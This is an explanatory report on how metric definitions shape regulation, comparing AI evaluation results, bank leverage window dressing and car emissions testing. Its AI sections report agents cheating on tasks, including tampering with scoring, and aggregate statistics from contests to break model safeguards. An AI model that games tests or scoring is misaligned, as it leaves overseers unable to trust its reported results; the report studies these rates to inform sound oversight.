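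The floor does not reduce variation above it. If one bank's models give €75 million for these assets and another's give €95 million, both can keep using their figures. The floor also makes a bank with very safe loans hold more capital than its risk warrants, which was the original complaint about fixed weights. And the floor has to come from something simpler than the models it limits. In the second trading-book round, the Basel Committee looked at an earlier floor for complex securitised positions. Banks calculated the inputs to that floor with their own models, and it varied more from bank to bank than any other measure in the exercise.

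Regulators also have a cruder backstop in the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights altogether.

### One model, several institutes

In the autumn of 2024, government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran a similar exercise for AI, each giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same public tests. The table shows the scores published in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

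| Institute | School maths problems | Reading test with some unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

All three gave the model eight worked examples before each maths problem and had it reason step by step, yet their results differed by more than five percentage points. They compared their code and the model's answers and traced the gap to how each program picked out the final answer and how much text the model could write. The correction raised Singapore's score to 96.2%, cutting the failure rate from 10.1% to 3.8%. Under a law that allowed a failure rate of up to 5%, the model would have failed before the correction and passed afterwards.

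The three institutes' scores on the reading test were more than nine points apart because each ran the test in a different but reasonable way, so there was no mistake to correct. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions. The other two gave basic instructions, Singapore with four examples and Britain with none. The scores differed this much even though the institutes had nothing to gain from a high or low one. A developer could try all three set-ups and report the score it liked best.

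*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Two models attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information in each of several languages. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed between 14% and 35%.

An agent that passed 40% of the tasks didn't necessarily do harm in all of the other 60%. When a user asked for something harmful, the agent passed only by refusing outright. When the request was harmless, the agent failed if it refused or, in some tasks, if it couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. A regulator worried about fraud would probably want to count those failures separately.

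The result also depended on who marked the answers. One AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some agents started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask for clarification. The humans failed these agents for partly complying, while some of the AI judges passed them because they hadn't completed the request. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but not in Mandarin Chinese.

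Seah and colleagues calculated the pass rate over all tasks, but the disagreement rate over only the tasks that the human annotators could classify. Suppose the annotators pass 62 of the 156 tasks, fail 78 and can't classify 16. The pass rate is then 40% over all tasks, or 44% over those they could classify. Some annotators were also quicker than others to call a task unclassifiable.

Small changes in set-up don't always matter. In another part of the exercise, institutes tested two models on hacking challenges and varied the conditions one at a time. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools made a significant difference. Doubling the text allowance barely helped the model that kept running out of it. The choice of challenges mattered most. More randomness in the answers made one model perform worse but didn't affect the other, so a rule that fixed this setting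 could favour one developer over another. A legal definition probably doesn't need to cover every detail, but experiments are needed to find out which details it can leave out.

The number of attempts clearly mattered. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge, and in a set of 79 challenges, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others. A challenge solved once in ten tries counts as a tenth of a success if a regulator averages over attempts, but as a full success if the regulator wants to know whether the model can solve it at all.

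### Failures out of what?

Two organisations can run the same test, collect the same answers and still publish rates that rank the models differently. Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 factual questions. Model A gets 600 right. Of the other 400, it answers 236 (59%) wrongly and declines the rest. Model B gets 300 right. Of the other 700, it answers 280 (40%) wrongly and declines the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
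|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong | 236 | 280 |
| Declined | 164 | 420 |
| Wrong, per question not answered correctly | 59% | 40% |
| Wrong, per question asked | 23.6% | 28% |
| Wrong, per attempted answer | 28.2% | 48.3% |

Among the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Model A has the higher rate of wrong answers, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall because it answers more questions correctly. If one country capped that rate at 50% and another capped wrong answers at 25% of all questions asked, A would exceed only the first country's limit and B only the second's.

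The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" of this kind. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides the number of incorrect answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, which include partial answers and refusals. This denominator suits the test, which is meant to show whether a model holds back when it doesn't know something, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). But a hospital that wants to know how many wrong answers its staff will receive needs the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions asked.

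The company's figures from autumn 2026 show how far apart the two error rates can be. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and had a net score of 46. If the net score is correct minus incorrect answers per 100 questions, the model got about 22% of all questions wrong, which is about 69% of those it didn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon has the lower error rate with either denominator, so changing the denominator doesn't always reverse the ranking as it does in the example.

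Even specialists get the denominator wrong. The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Under that definition, correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions.

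OpenAI published results from a test on real ChatGPT requests in which the ranking of o3 and GPT-4o depended on the metric. o3 got a slightly smaller share of its factual claims wrong (12.7%, against 12.9% for GPT-4o), but more of its responses contained at least one major error (22.0%, against 20.6%). The difference per claim is too small to mean much, and the figures per response count only major errors. However, o3 made more claims per response, which gave it more chances to get one wrong.

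### One attempt or a hundred

A failure rate also depends on how long somebody keeps trying. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on 1% of attempts to get dangerous information out of it, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that they fail at least once in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The developer can truthfully report a failure rate of 1%, and a regulator who is thinking about a persistent attacker can truthfully report 63%.

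Attempts in the real world aren't independent, though. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, includes contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In one set of results, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded on 2.8% of them. If each attempt had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, a participant who made 100 attempts would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only 1,179 of them, or 26%, ever succeeded. Skill must explain some of this, and many people may have tried only a few times. Success rates also varied by model, from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt in the November 2026 contest.

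The 63% figure can therefore be far too high for an ordinary user. It can also be too low, because once one skilled person publishes a method that works every time, the next person needs only one attempt.

### Cheating rates

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

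An average of 8% could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in two of the 25 and never in the others. A company whose work resembles those two would have a serious problem that the average doesn't show. News reports can also make it less clear what a percentage is measuring. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, wrote that Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios, but one scenario out of 25 is 4%.

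Other testers define cheating differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts any shortcut that goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In UK AISI's tests, which ran each model 475 times on hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time. Comparing that rate with Astra's 0.8% can't show that OpenAI's models have improved, because both the tasks and the definitions changed.

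The choice of denominator can more than double the cheating rate within a single study. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking challenges. On average, they passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so 15.4% of all runs were passes obtained by cheating. Those runs make up 37.1% of passes, the figure the paper leads with. The paper contrasts this figure with an American government audit that found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a similar benchmark, and with another study that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Some of that contrast is real, but an audit of all logs will usually give a lower rate than an audit of successes because failed runs make the denominator larger.

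### Whether any law fixes the denominator

None of the AI laws compared earlier sets a maximum failure rate for a frontier model, so none has needed to specify a denominator. Levy and Perl (2026) similarly find in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major framework puts a number on acceptable risk or provides a method for checking whether a system meets it. Their survey is wider and includes China's rules, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the voluntary risk framework of the American standards institute NIST.

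In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once per billion operating hours. Because the denominator is hours, the rule is easy to apply to a whole fleet. An airline whose planes fly 50 million hours a year should expect at most one such failure every 20 years.

Levy and Perl want AI regulators to work in a similar way. A regulator would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then check the system from outside by making many slightly altered copies of an input and estimating how likely the alterations are to produce a wrong answer. Repeating this over a random sample of inputs gives a rate for a whole category, with a margin of error. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1% of the true figure.

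If the authority chose the range of inputs, the developer could no longer pick the questions, which would deal with much of the denominator problem. Choosing that range would be harder for a general-purpose model, whose users can type anything, than for the automatic braking system used to demonstrate the method. The method also relies on a statistical assumption that doesn't hold for every kind of input. And it measures accidental errors, not failures under deliberate attack, so a certified model could still answer a dangerous request if someone kept rewording it.

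## Observed banks: leverage measured on one day or as an average

Bank leverage rules come close to an experiment in metric definitions. Under Basel III, the reforms that the Basel Committee agreed after the 2008 crisis, international banks face the same minimum leverage ratio of 3%. In some countries they report the ratio on the last day of the quarter, and in others its average over the quarter. If banks exploit definitions, those that report a single day should shrink their balance sheets just before the quarter ends, while those that report an average should have little reason to.

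### One ratio, two time windows

Because the leverage ratio ignores risk weights, it treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling company alike:

Leverage ratio = capital ÷ total exposure

Exposure is roughly everything on a bank's balance sheet, plus some commitments that don't appear there. Suppose a bank has €40 billion in capital, and its exposure averages €1,250 billion over the quarter but is €1,100 billion on the last day.

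Average: 40 ÷ 1,250 = 3.2%

Quarter-end: 40 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 3.6%

Both figures are accurate and above the 3% minimum, but the largest banks also need a buffer on top of it. If this bank's buffer is half a percentage point, it needs 3.5%, which it meets on the quarter-end figure but not on the average. Shrinking a balance sheet for the reporting date and letting it grow back afterwards is called window dressing.

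According to the Basel Committee's *Statement on leverage ratio window-dressing behaviour* (2018), banks must meet the 3% minimum at all times but need only disclose their quarter-end ratio, though some jurisdictions require averages. Banks based in the United States and Britain reported most parts of the ratio as daily averages, as described in a 2017 post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Euro area and Swiss banks used quarter-end values.

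Repo borrowing is the easiest thing for a bank to shrink. A repo, or repurchase agreement, is in effect a short loan in which the borrower sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) gives the example of a dealer that borrows $10 million overnight at an annual rate of 2%, hands over US Treasury notes worth about $10.1 million, and pays back $10,000,556 the next day.

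When a dealer borrows cash through a repo, the notes it provides as collateral stay on its balance sheet and the cash is added, so the loan increases its exposure. A bank can let its overnight repos run out on 31 March, report a smaller balance sheet, and borrow again on 1 April. This barely changes its risk-weighted ratio, because cash has a risk weight of zero.

### The American repo market at quarter-end

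Munyan, working with the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, used confidential daily records of the American tri-party repo market from July 2008 to July 2014. In this market, a clearing bank acts as an intermediary between borrower and lender and holds the securities. The borrowers were 63 dealers, many of them owned by banks, and most of the lenders were money market funds or securities lenders. Munyan compared borrowing on the days around each quarter-end with its usual level in the same quarter.

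| Home of the dealer's parent bank | Usual borrowing | Change on the last day of the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $725 billion | −$11 billion (not statistically significant) |
| Europe | $856 billion | −$151 billion |
| Japan | $43 billion | −$9 billion |
| Whole market, including dealers not owned by banks | $1,749 billion | −$169 billion |

The European banks' dealers cut their borrowing by about 18% at quarter-end, and the American banks' dealers cut theirs by less than 2%. Borrowing was already falling five trading days before the quarter ended, and about two thirds of the drop had reversed by the first day of the next quarter. European borrowing didn't fall at other month-ends, so the drop wasn't a monthly routine.

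Munyan attributes the contrast mainly to reporting. American banks reported quarterly averages as well as quarter-end figures, while the foreign banks reported only quarter-end figures. Other differences between the countries' rules may also have contributed.

A shortage of cash among lenders doesn't seem to explain why the foreign dealers borrowed less. Munyan tested this by comparing how much the same lender provided to different dealers at the same time. A fund short of cash would have had to cut its lending generally, with no particular reason to single out foreign banks. The funds also had about $20 billion they couldn't invest each quarter-end, until the Federal Reserve began taking their money through its own programme in September 2013. Foreign dealers whose parent banks had been more leveraged in the previous quarter cut their borrowing more. Dealers also sold a lot of bonds from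 government-backed agencies in the last days of the quarter, then bought them back once the next quarter began.

Those sales were real, which matters for whether this was arbitrage or fraud. Before it collapsed in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers used a scheme called Repo 105 to book repos as outright sales, although it still had to buy the securities back. Munyan found no such obligation in the foreign banks' sales. Their balance sheets were smaller on the day they reported, but not on most of the other 61 trading days of an average quarter.

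The study's data end before 2015, when banks began to disclose the new leverage ratio, which limits what it can show about Basel III. The foreign banks must have been window dressing for older rules or for investors. *How has monetary and regulatory policy affected trading relationships*, a study of the same market, traces window dressing back to the 1800s and argues that regional differences in applying Basel III later gave foreign dealers another incentive.

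### After banks started disclosing the ratio

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, examined the years after 2015 in *III. The financial sector* (2018), a chapter of its annual economic report. The chapter uses data from American money market funds on the dollars that banks borrow from them through repos. Year-end contractions in this borrowing by major euro area banks grew from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion after disclosure began. Swiss banks showed a similar pattern, but it was weaker among British and American banks, which use averages.

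The British banks are the most useful part of this comparison because they are European but behaved more like the American banks, with which they shared a reporting window. From Munyan's figures alone, the difference between European and American banks could be due to different habits or customers.

This evidence is descriptive, with no statistical controls, and the BIS points out that taxes also give banks a reason to shrink at year-end. The rules also differed in other ways. The largest American banks had to keep a bigger margin above 3% than their European rivals, though that should have given them more reason to window-dress.

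The effect on the average bank's ratio was modest. The contraction at the end of 2017 was about 1.4% of the banks' total exposure, which would raise the example bank's ratio from 3.2% to about 3.25%. But the 1.4% figure covers only one kind of borrowing in one currency.

### Euro repos and the length of the contract

The most convincing evidence on cause comes from the euro area. *Window dressing of regulatory metrics* (Bassi, Behn and colleagues, 2024) examines individual repo transactions by 36 large euro area banks between September 2016 and June 2021. The banks cut the repos on their balance sheets by about 12.5% (€66 billion) before an ordinary quarter-end and by up to 25% (€132 billion) before a year-end.

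The researchers had no comparison group of banks that reported an average, so they used contract length to test for window dressing. A one-week repo signed six trading days before the reporting date will have ended by then, but one signed a few days later will still be on the balance sheet and count toward reported leverage. If banks are window dressing, contracts of each length should start to decline when new ones would still be open on the reporting date.

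Two-week repo volumes started to fall ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week volumes five or six days before, and overnight volumes only in the last two days. A Christmas lull wouldn't follow that schedule. Repo interest rates fell at the same time, which suggests that banks wanted to borrow less. If lenders had been holding back, rates should have risen.

Bassi and colleagues then compared banks with stronger and weaker incentives to cut repos. The average bank cut its repos by €1.8 billion at an ordinary quarter-end. Banks in the lower half by leverage ratio, which had more to gain, cut theirs by €1.7 billion more than banks in the upper half. Neither a bank's risk-weighted capital ratio nor its liquidity ratio made a difference. The banks seem to have been responding to the particular metrics that repos affect, and general caution about how they looked would not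 easily explain this pattern.

Averages across banks can hide large differences between them. *Closing the blinds on banks' window dressing* (2024), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, reports that the leverage ratio at quarter-end differed from the quarter's average by around 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at several banks, and by 0.9 points at one. The example bank's gap of 0.4 points is therefore realistic for the more active window dressers. A gap of 0.9 points is nearly a third of the 3% requirement. The post calls these differences "reductions" in the ratio, which is almost certainly a slip. As it explains earlier, a bank improves its leverage ratio by lowering its exposure, so window dressing makes the quarter-end ratio higher than the average.

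### A surcharge based on one day a year

Banks also have a reason to shrink at year-end in particular. The Basel Committee's framework for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the whole financial system, scores each bank on 13 indicators, mostly using year-end data. A higher score means a higher capital surcharge.

Suppose a bank's score is 240 for most of the year, and the surcharge rises from 1% to 1.5% of risk-weighted assets at 230 points. If the bank cuts its score by 15% for the year-end, to 204, the 1% surcharge applies. On €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, that lowers its required capital by €2.5 billion.

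A 15% reduction is at the top of the ECB's range for the difference between year-end scores and scores at other times. The ECB also cites estimates that window dressing let up to 13 banks lower their capital requirements between 2014 and 2020, and that three of them avoided being classed as G-SIBs. Because the framework scores banks relative to one another, a bank that doesn't window-dress can end up with too high a surcharge. In the euro repo data, G-SIBs cut their repos by €2.7 billion more than other banks at ordinary quarter-ends and by €7.6 billion more at year-ends, when the score was measured.

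### What averaging changes

Daily averaging removes most of the benefit of cutting exposure for a single day. If the example bank has €1,250 billion of exposure for 61 days and cuts it by €150 billion on the last day of a 62-day quarter, its average exposure falls by only €2.4 billion and its leverage ratio stays at 3.2%. To report 3.6%, it would have to keep its exposure at the lower level for the whole quarter, which would be ordinary compliance.

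But "average" also needs a definition, and some jurisdictions have used month-end values. With exposure of €1,250 billion at the first two month-ends and €1,100 billion at the third, the average is €1,200 billion and the ratio is 3.3%. If the bank cuts its exposure to €1,100 billion on just the three month-end days, it can report 3.6%.

Averaging seems to work, since the dips are small in countries where banks report averages. Making banks publish more may not be enough. EU legislators required large banks to report and disclose quarterly averages and daily amounts for repos and similar transactions. Yet in December 2023 the ECB's supervisors raised the leverage requirements of several banks, partly because their ratios had varied strongly around reporting dates.

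Because averaging counts every day, it may also lead a bank to offer its clients fewer repos all year. The Risk.net article *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* describes a trade-off in the G-SIB reforms, which could calm repo markets at year-end but reduce the balance sheet space that banks make available.

In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using daily averages for the most important items in the G-SIB score. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three associations that represent banks and other financial firms, replied that the proposal lacked robust evidence. They were partly right about the size of the problem, since the Committee's own research attributed only around half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing by G-SIBs, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Half is still a large share, though,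 and the timing of the euro repo contracts is hard to explain without window dressing. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing in the G-SIB framework on 16 October 2026, and opened a consultation on the rest of the method the same day.

The Federal Reserve has been slower. It proposed in 2023 that most of the indicators for American surcharges be averaged over the year, but had still not finished revising the surcharge by early December 2026. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). That report leaves open whether the final version will include averaging.

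One component of the American surcharge divides a bank's short-term borrowing from other institutions by its risk-weighted assets, and part of the argument in Washington has been over that denominator. If two banks each borrow $300 billion this way, and one has $1,500 billion of risk-weighted assets while the other has $600 billion, their ratios are 20% and 50%. Without the denominator, both would have the same figure and the first bank would lose its advantage. Volkova (2026) reported in *Clash of titans* that when the Fed proposed removing the denominator, JPMorganChase and Bank of America raised concerns, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were in favour.

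A government can take part in a common standard and still require more. The American surcharge was never identical to the international one, and *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six large American banks face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method and that the gap has reached a record.

### Moving the business abroad

A bank can also respond to strict rules by doing more business in countries with lighter ones. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* that banks had transferred funds to markets with fewer regulations. This pattern was significantly stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well, and light rules alone didn't attract much money.

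Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, studied 916 cross-border bank takeovers announced between 1995 and 2012. The buyers tended to come from countries with stricter regulation than their targets' countries. Share prices rose more on the announcement when the buyer's home rules were stricter, which Karolyi and Taboada interpret as a sign of a mostly benign form of arbitrage.

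The search for growth could also explain some of these patterns, since a bank from a rich, slow-growing country with strict rules may buy one in a fast-growing country with lax rules. Researchers can control for growth, distance and language, but not for every reason to invest abroad. Repo data have much less of this problem, because the incentive to shrink appears on a known date and disappears the next morning. The evidence that banks exploit a measurement window is therefore stronger than the evidence that they move to escape strict rules.

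### Why training compute is different

The researchers caught the banks because the banks' borrowing fell and then rebounded. Banks report every quarter, auditors check their annual accounts, and central banks had daily records that didn't depend on the reported ratios. A training run can't be undone, so a developer that plans around a compute threshold produces no similar fall and rebound. The regulator receives one total for the model and has no equivalent of a mid-quarter figure to compare it with. Averaging wouldn't help, because training compute is a running total.

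The banks' experience applies more directly to AI metrics that can go up and down. Suppose a law limits how often a model may answer dangerous requests, and an official tests the model during one announced week a year. The developer could run extra filters that week, reducing the share of these requests the model answers to 1%, and then remove them, after which the model answers 5% for the rest of the year. The official would record 1%, although the average over the year is 4.9%.

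The $500 million revenue test in the American state laws has a similar weakness. A company that has earned $490 million by mid-December could delay a $20 million sale until January and avoid being classed as a large developer for another year. If its revenue kept growing, it probably couldn't do this a second time.

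## Observed carmakers: official emissions and emissions on the road

A carmaker can build a car that does well in the official test, though it can't cut its emissions for one day as a bank can cut its borrowing. Every EU country uses the same laboratory test for carbon dioxide (CO2), so carmakers can't exploit differences between national definitions. They have instead exploited differences between the test and ordinary driving, and may also have exploited differences in how strictly national authorities apply the rules.

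### How a car gets its certificate

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority has to certify it, a process called type approval. One country's certificate is valid across the EU. The authority accredits testing bodies, known as technical services, which test a prototype in their own laboratory or the carmaker's. According to a European Parliament inquiry cited in the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019), most testing took place in carmakers' own laboratories, and a carmaker could test a new model many times before inviting a technical service for the final test.

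In 2009 the EU introduced CO2 targets that apply to the average emissions of all the new cars a carmaker sells, with an adjustment for weight. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026), an article by a pseudonymous analyst, gives the EU-wide target for 2025 to 2029 as 93.6 grams per kilometre (g/km). A carmaker that misses its target pays €95 per g/km over the target for every new car it registered that year. If it registered 500,000 cars and missed by 2 g/km, it would owe €95 million.

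### The old test and the new one

In the laboratory, the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The EU used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) until 2017, when it switched to the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), developed by a United Nations working group. The new test became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later.

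| | NEDC | WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Distance | 11 km | 23.25 km |
| Average speed | 34 km/h | 46.5 km/h |
| Top speed | 120 km/h | 131 km/h |
| Urban driving | 66% | 52% |
| Optional equipment | Ignored | Included |

The NEDC also gave carmakers a lot of freedom in preparing the test car. The European Court of Auditors lists tyre pressure, brake adjustment, test weight, temperature and the timing of gear changes among the flexibilities that some carmakers exploited. Carmakers could also disable parts such as the alternator, which uses engine power to charge the battery. Each of these could make the test car burn a little less fuel than the cars customers bought.

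The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the result by comparing official figures with the fuel consumption that drivers record on a German website, spritmonitor.de. From 2001 to 2016, the average official figure for new cars fell from 170 to 118 g/km, or 31%. Emissions on the road fell from 182 to 165 g/km, or 9%. The gap grew from 7% to 40% of the official figure, although the test cycle stayed the same.

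The new test narrowed this gap without any change to the cars. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) covers combustion and hybrid cars built in 2022, which emitted an average of 162 g/km on the road. To compare them with older cars, the researchers used a factor of 1.21 to convert their WLTP figures into NEDC equivalents, which averaged 118 g/km. The cars therefore emitted 37% more on the road than the old test would have shown, and 14% more than the new test showed. Euractiv used the 14% figure in its headline, *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*.

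That 14% gap was up from 8% in 2018, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024), which reports results from more than 160,000 cars. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, objected that drivers' own records were "not fully representative" and that the cars' fuel meters were the only official source.

ACEA had a point, since people who log every tank of fuel may drive differently from everyone else, but meter data also show a gap between official and on-road emissions. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), the ICCT's next report under that title, analysed meter data from cars registered between 2021 and 2023. It covered about eight million vehicles and found a gap of around 20% for conventional cars, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids*. Combustion cars' average emissions on the road had fallen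 by only 1% since 2018.

Carmakers also briefly had a reason to overstate their official emissions. The EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point based on the new test, so a higher starting point would mean easier targets. In 2018 the European Commission examined 114 newly approved vehicles and found that the values carmakers declared were on average about 4.5% higher than the measured ones, with differences of up to 15%. Suppose a carmaker's cars measured 110 g/km and it declared 115. A 30% cut would set its target at 80.5 g/km instead of 77. The Commission responded by basing the starting point on the measured values.

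### Plug-in hybrids and the utility factor

A plug-in hybrid has an electric motor, with a battery that the owner can charge from the grid, and a petrol or diesel engine for when the battery runs low. A laboratory can measure the car's emissions in each mode, but not how often the owner will plug it in. The test therefore uses an assumed share of driving in electric mode, called the utility factor, which rises with the car's electric range.

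C = U × E + (1 − U) × G

C is the official CO2 figure, U is the utility factor, E is the car's emissions in electric mode and G is its emissions in engine mode. Suppose a car emits nothing in electric mode and 150 g/km in engine mode.

With a utility factor of 84%: 0.84 × 0 + 0.16 × 150 = 24 g/km

With a utility factor of 27%: 0.27 × 0 + 0.73 × 150 ≈ 110 g/km

In *Smoke screen*, a report for the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), Navas Gohlke and Gimbert (2025) found that the official test assumed plug-in hybrids registered from 2021 to 2023 drove an average of 84% of their distance on electricity alone. Their owners drove only 27% of the distance that way.

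Researchers can compare official emissions with emissions on the road because new cars in the EU have had to carry fuel meters since 2021. The meters record the fuel or electricity a car uses and the distance it covers, according to the European Environment Agency. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert used data from more than 800,000 plug-in hybrids and found that cars registered in 2021 emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, while those registered in 2023 emitted 4.9 times theirs. For 2024, T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports 145 g/km on the road against 24 g/km in the test, based on 220,000 cars. Conventional combustion cars averaged 169 g/km on the road, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less.

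Other organisations have found much the same as T&E, which campaigns for electric cars. The ICCT found gaps of 265% for 2021 and 400% for 2023, so emissions were about 3.7 and five times the official figures. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, found that all manufacturers exceeded their official fuel consumption by 300% to 500%. The exact multiple depends on the sample. When Navas Gohlke and Gimbert weighted the 2023 models by sales, the ratio fell from nearly five to four.

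### What the drivers did and what the carmakers did

Comparing 84% with 27% makes the utility factor look worse than it is, because the two numbers measure different things. The test's 84% is the share of distance driven in a mode that runs mainly on the battery, though the engine may still start on hills or during hard acceleration. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert put the real share of driving in that mode at 41%. The 27% excludes distance driven in that mode while the engine was running. A third measure, the share of the car's energy that comes from the grid, gives 31%.

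The engine helped a lot. In electric mode the cars emitted about 68 g/km on the road, against 8 g/km in the test, so the zero in the worked example is a simplification. Since the average for all driving was 135 g/km, the cars must have emitted about 180 g/km in engine mode. Those numbers allow a rough division of the gap:

| Share in electric mode | Emissions in electric mode | Average emissions |
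|---|---|---|
| 84% (assumed) | 8 g/km (test) | 36 g/km |
| 41% (real) | 8 g/km (test) | 109 g/km |
| 84% (assumed) | 68 g/km (real) | 86 g/km |
| 41% (real) | 68 g/km (real) | 134 g/km |

The share explains about three quarters of the difference between 36 and 134 g/km if it is corrected first, but only about half if the emissions in electric mode are corrected first. Either way, too little charging by drivers explains a large part of the difference, but not all of it.

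Carmakers decide how powerful the electric motor is. Emissions in electric mode averaged 45 g/km in cars whose motor had about 90% of the engine's power, and 105 g/km in cars whose motor had half the engine's power. The official formula gives carmakers a stronger reason to add range than to fit a more powerful motor, because a longer range raises the utility factor. Between 2021 and 2023, the average electric range grew by 25% and official emissions fell by 26%, while emissions on the road rose by 5%.

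This is close to regulatory arbitrage, since the official emissions figure improved but emissions on the road didn't. It is harder to say how much of this the carmakers intended. They can't make people charge their cars, and a longer electric range would reduce emissions if people did. But fuel meters have recorded actual fuel use for several years, and carmakers have continued to benefit from the more favourable assumption about charging.

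The benefit can be large. Suppose a carmaker registers a million cars in a year, and a tenth of them are plug-in hybrids that emit 145 g/km on the road but officially count as 24 g/km. Its fleet average is 12.1 g/km lower than it would be with the hybrids' real figures. If it would otherwise miss its target by that much, it saves about €1.15 billion in fines.

An AI regulator could make a similar assumption about how customers use a model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests with its safety filters on and 20% with them off. If the regulator assumes that 95% of these requests go through the filters, the official rate is just under 2%. If only half actually go through them, the real rate is 10.5%, and the regulator won't find out unless somebody measures how customers use the model.

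### The correction and the campaign against it

The EU decided to correct the utility factor in two steps. A car with an electric range of 70 km originally had a factor of more than 80%. The first step, which began in 2025, reduced it to 54%, and the second would reduce it to 34%. If the car emits 150 g/km in engine mode and nothing in electric mode, its official figure rises from less than 30 g/km to 69 g/km after the first step, and would rise to 99 g/km after the second.

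Navas Gohlke and Gimbert recalculated the official emissions of the cars in their data with each factor. Emissions on the road were still almost twice the official figure with the 2025 factor, but 18% higher with the next one, about the same gap as for conventional cars. Ariadne likewise concluded that the 2025 factor was too optimistic and that the next one was about right.

Carmakers responded to the first correction by increasing electric range. T&E's *Still smoking* (October 2026) reports that longer range offset three quarters of the increase in official emissions that the correction caused for the models that carmakers upgraded. For example, if the correction added 40 g/km to a car's figure, a bigger battery would take 30 g/km off. Some of that reduction may be real, because drivers who charge can cover more of their trips on electricity. But T&E blames the widening gap between official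 and road emissions largely on a shift to heavier, more powerful, longer-range models whose electric motors are too weak.

The second correction was due to begin on 29 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, ACEA wanted the EU to cancel it, and so did Horse, an engine company owned mainly by Renault and Geely. The same request appeared in a leaked industry paper. T&E estimated in 2025 that cancelling the correction would let carmakers meet their targets with battery-electric cars at 45% of sales instead of 58%.

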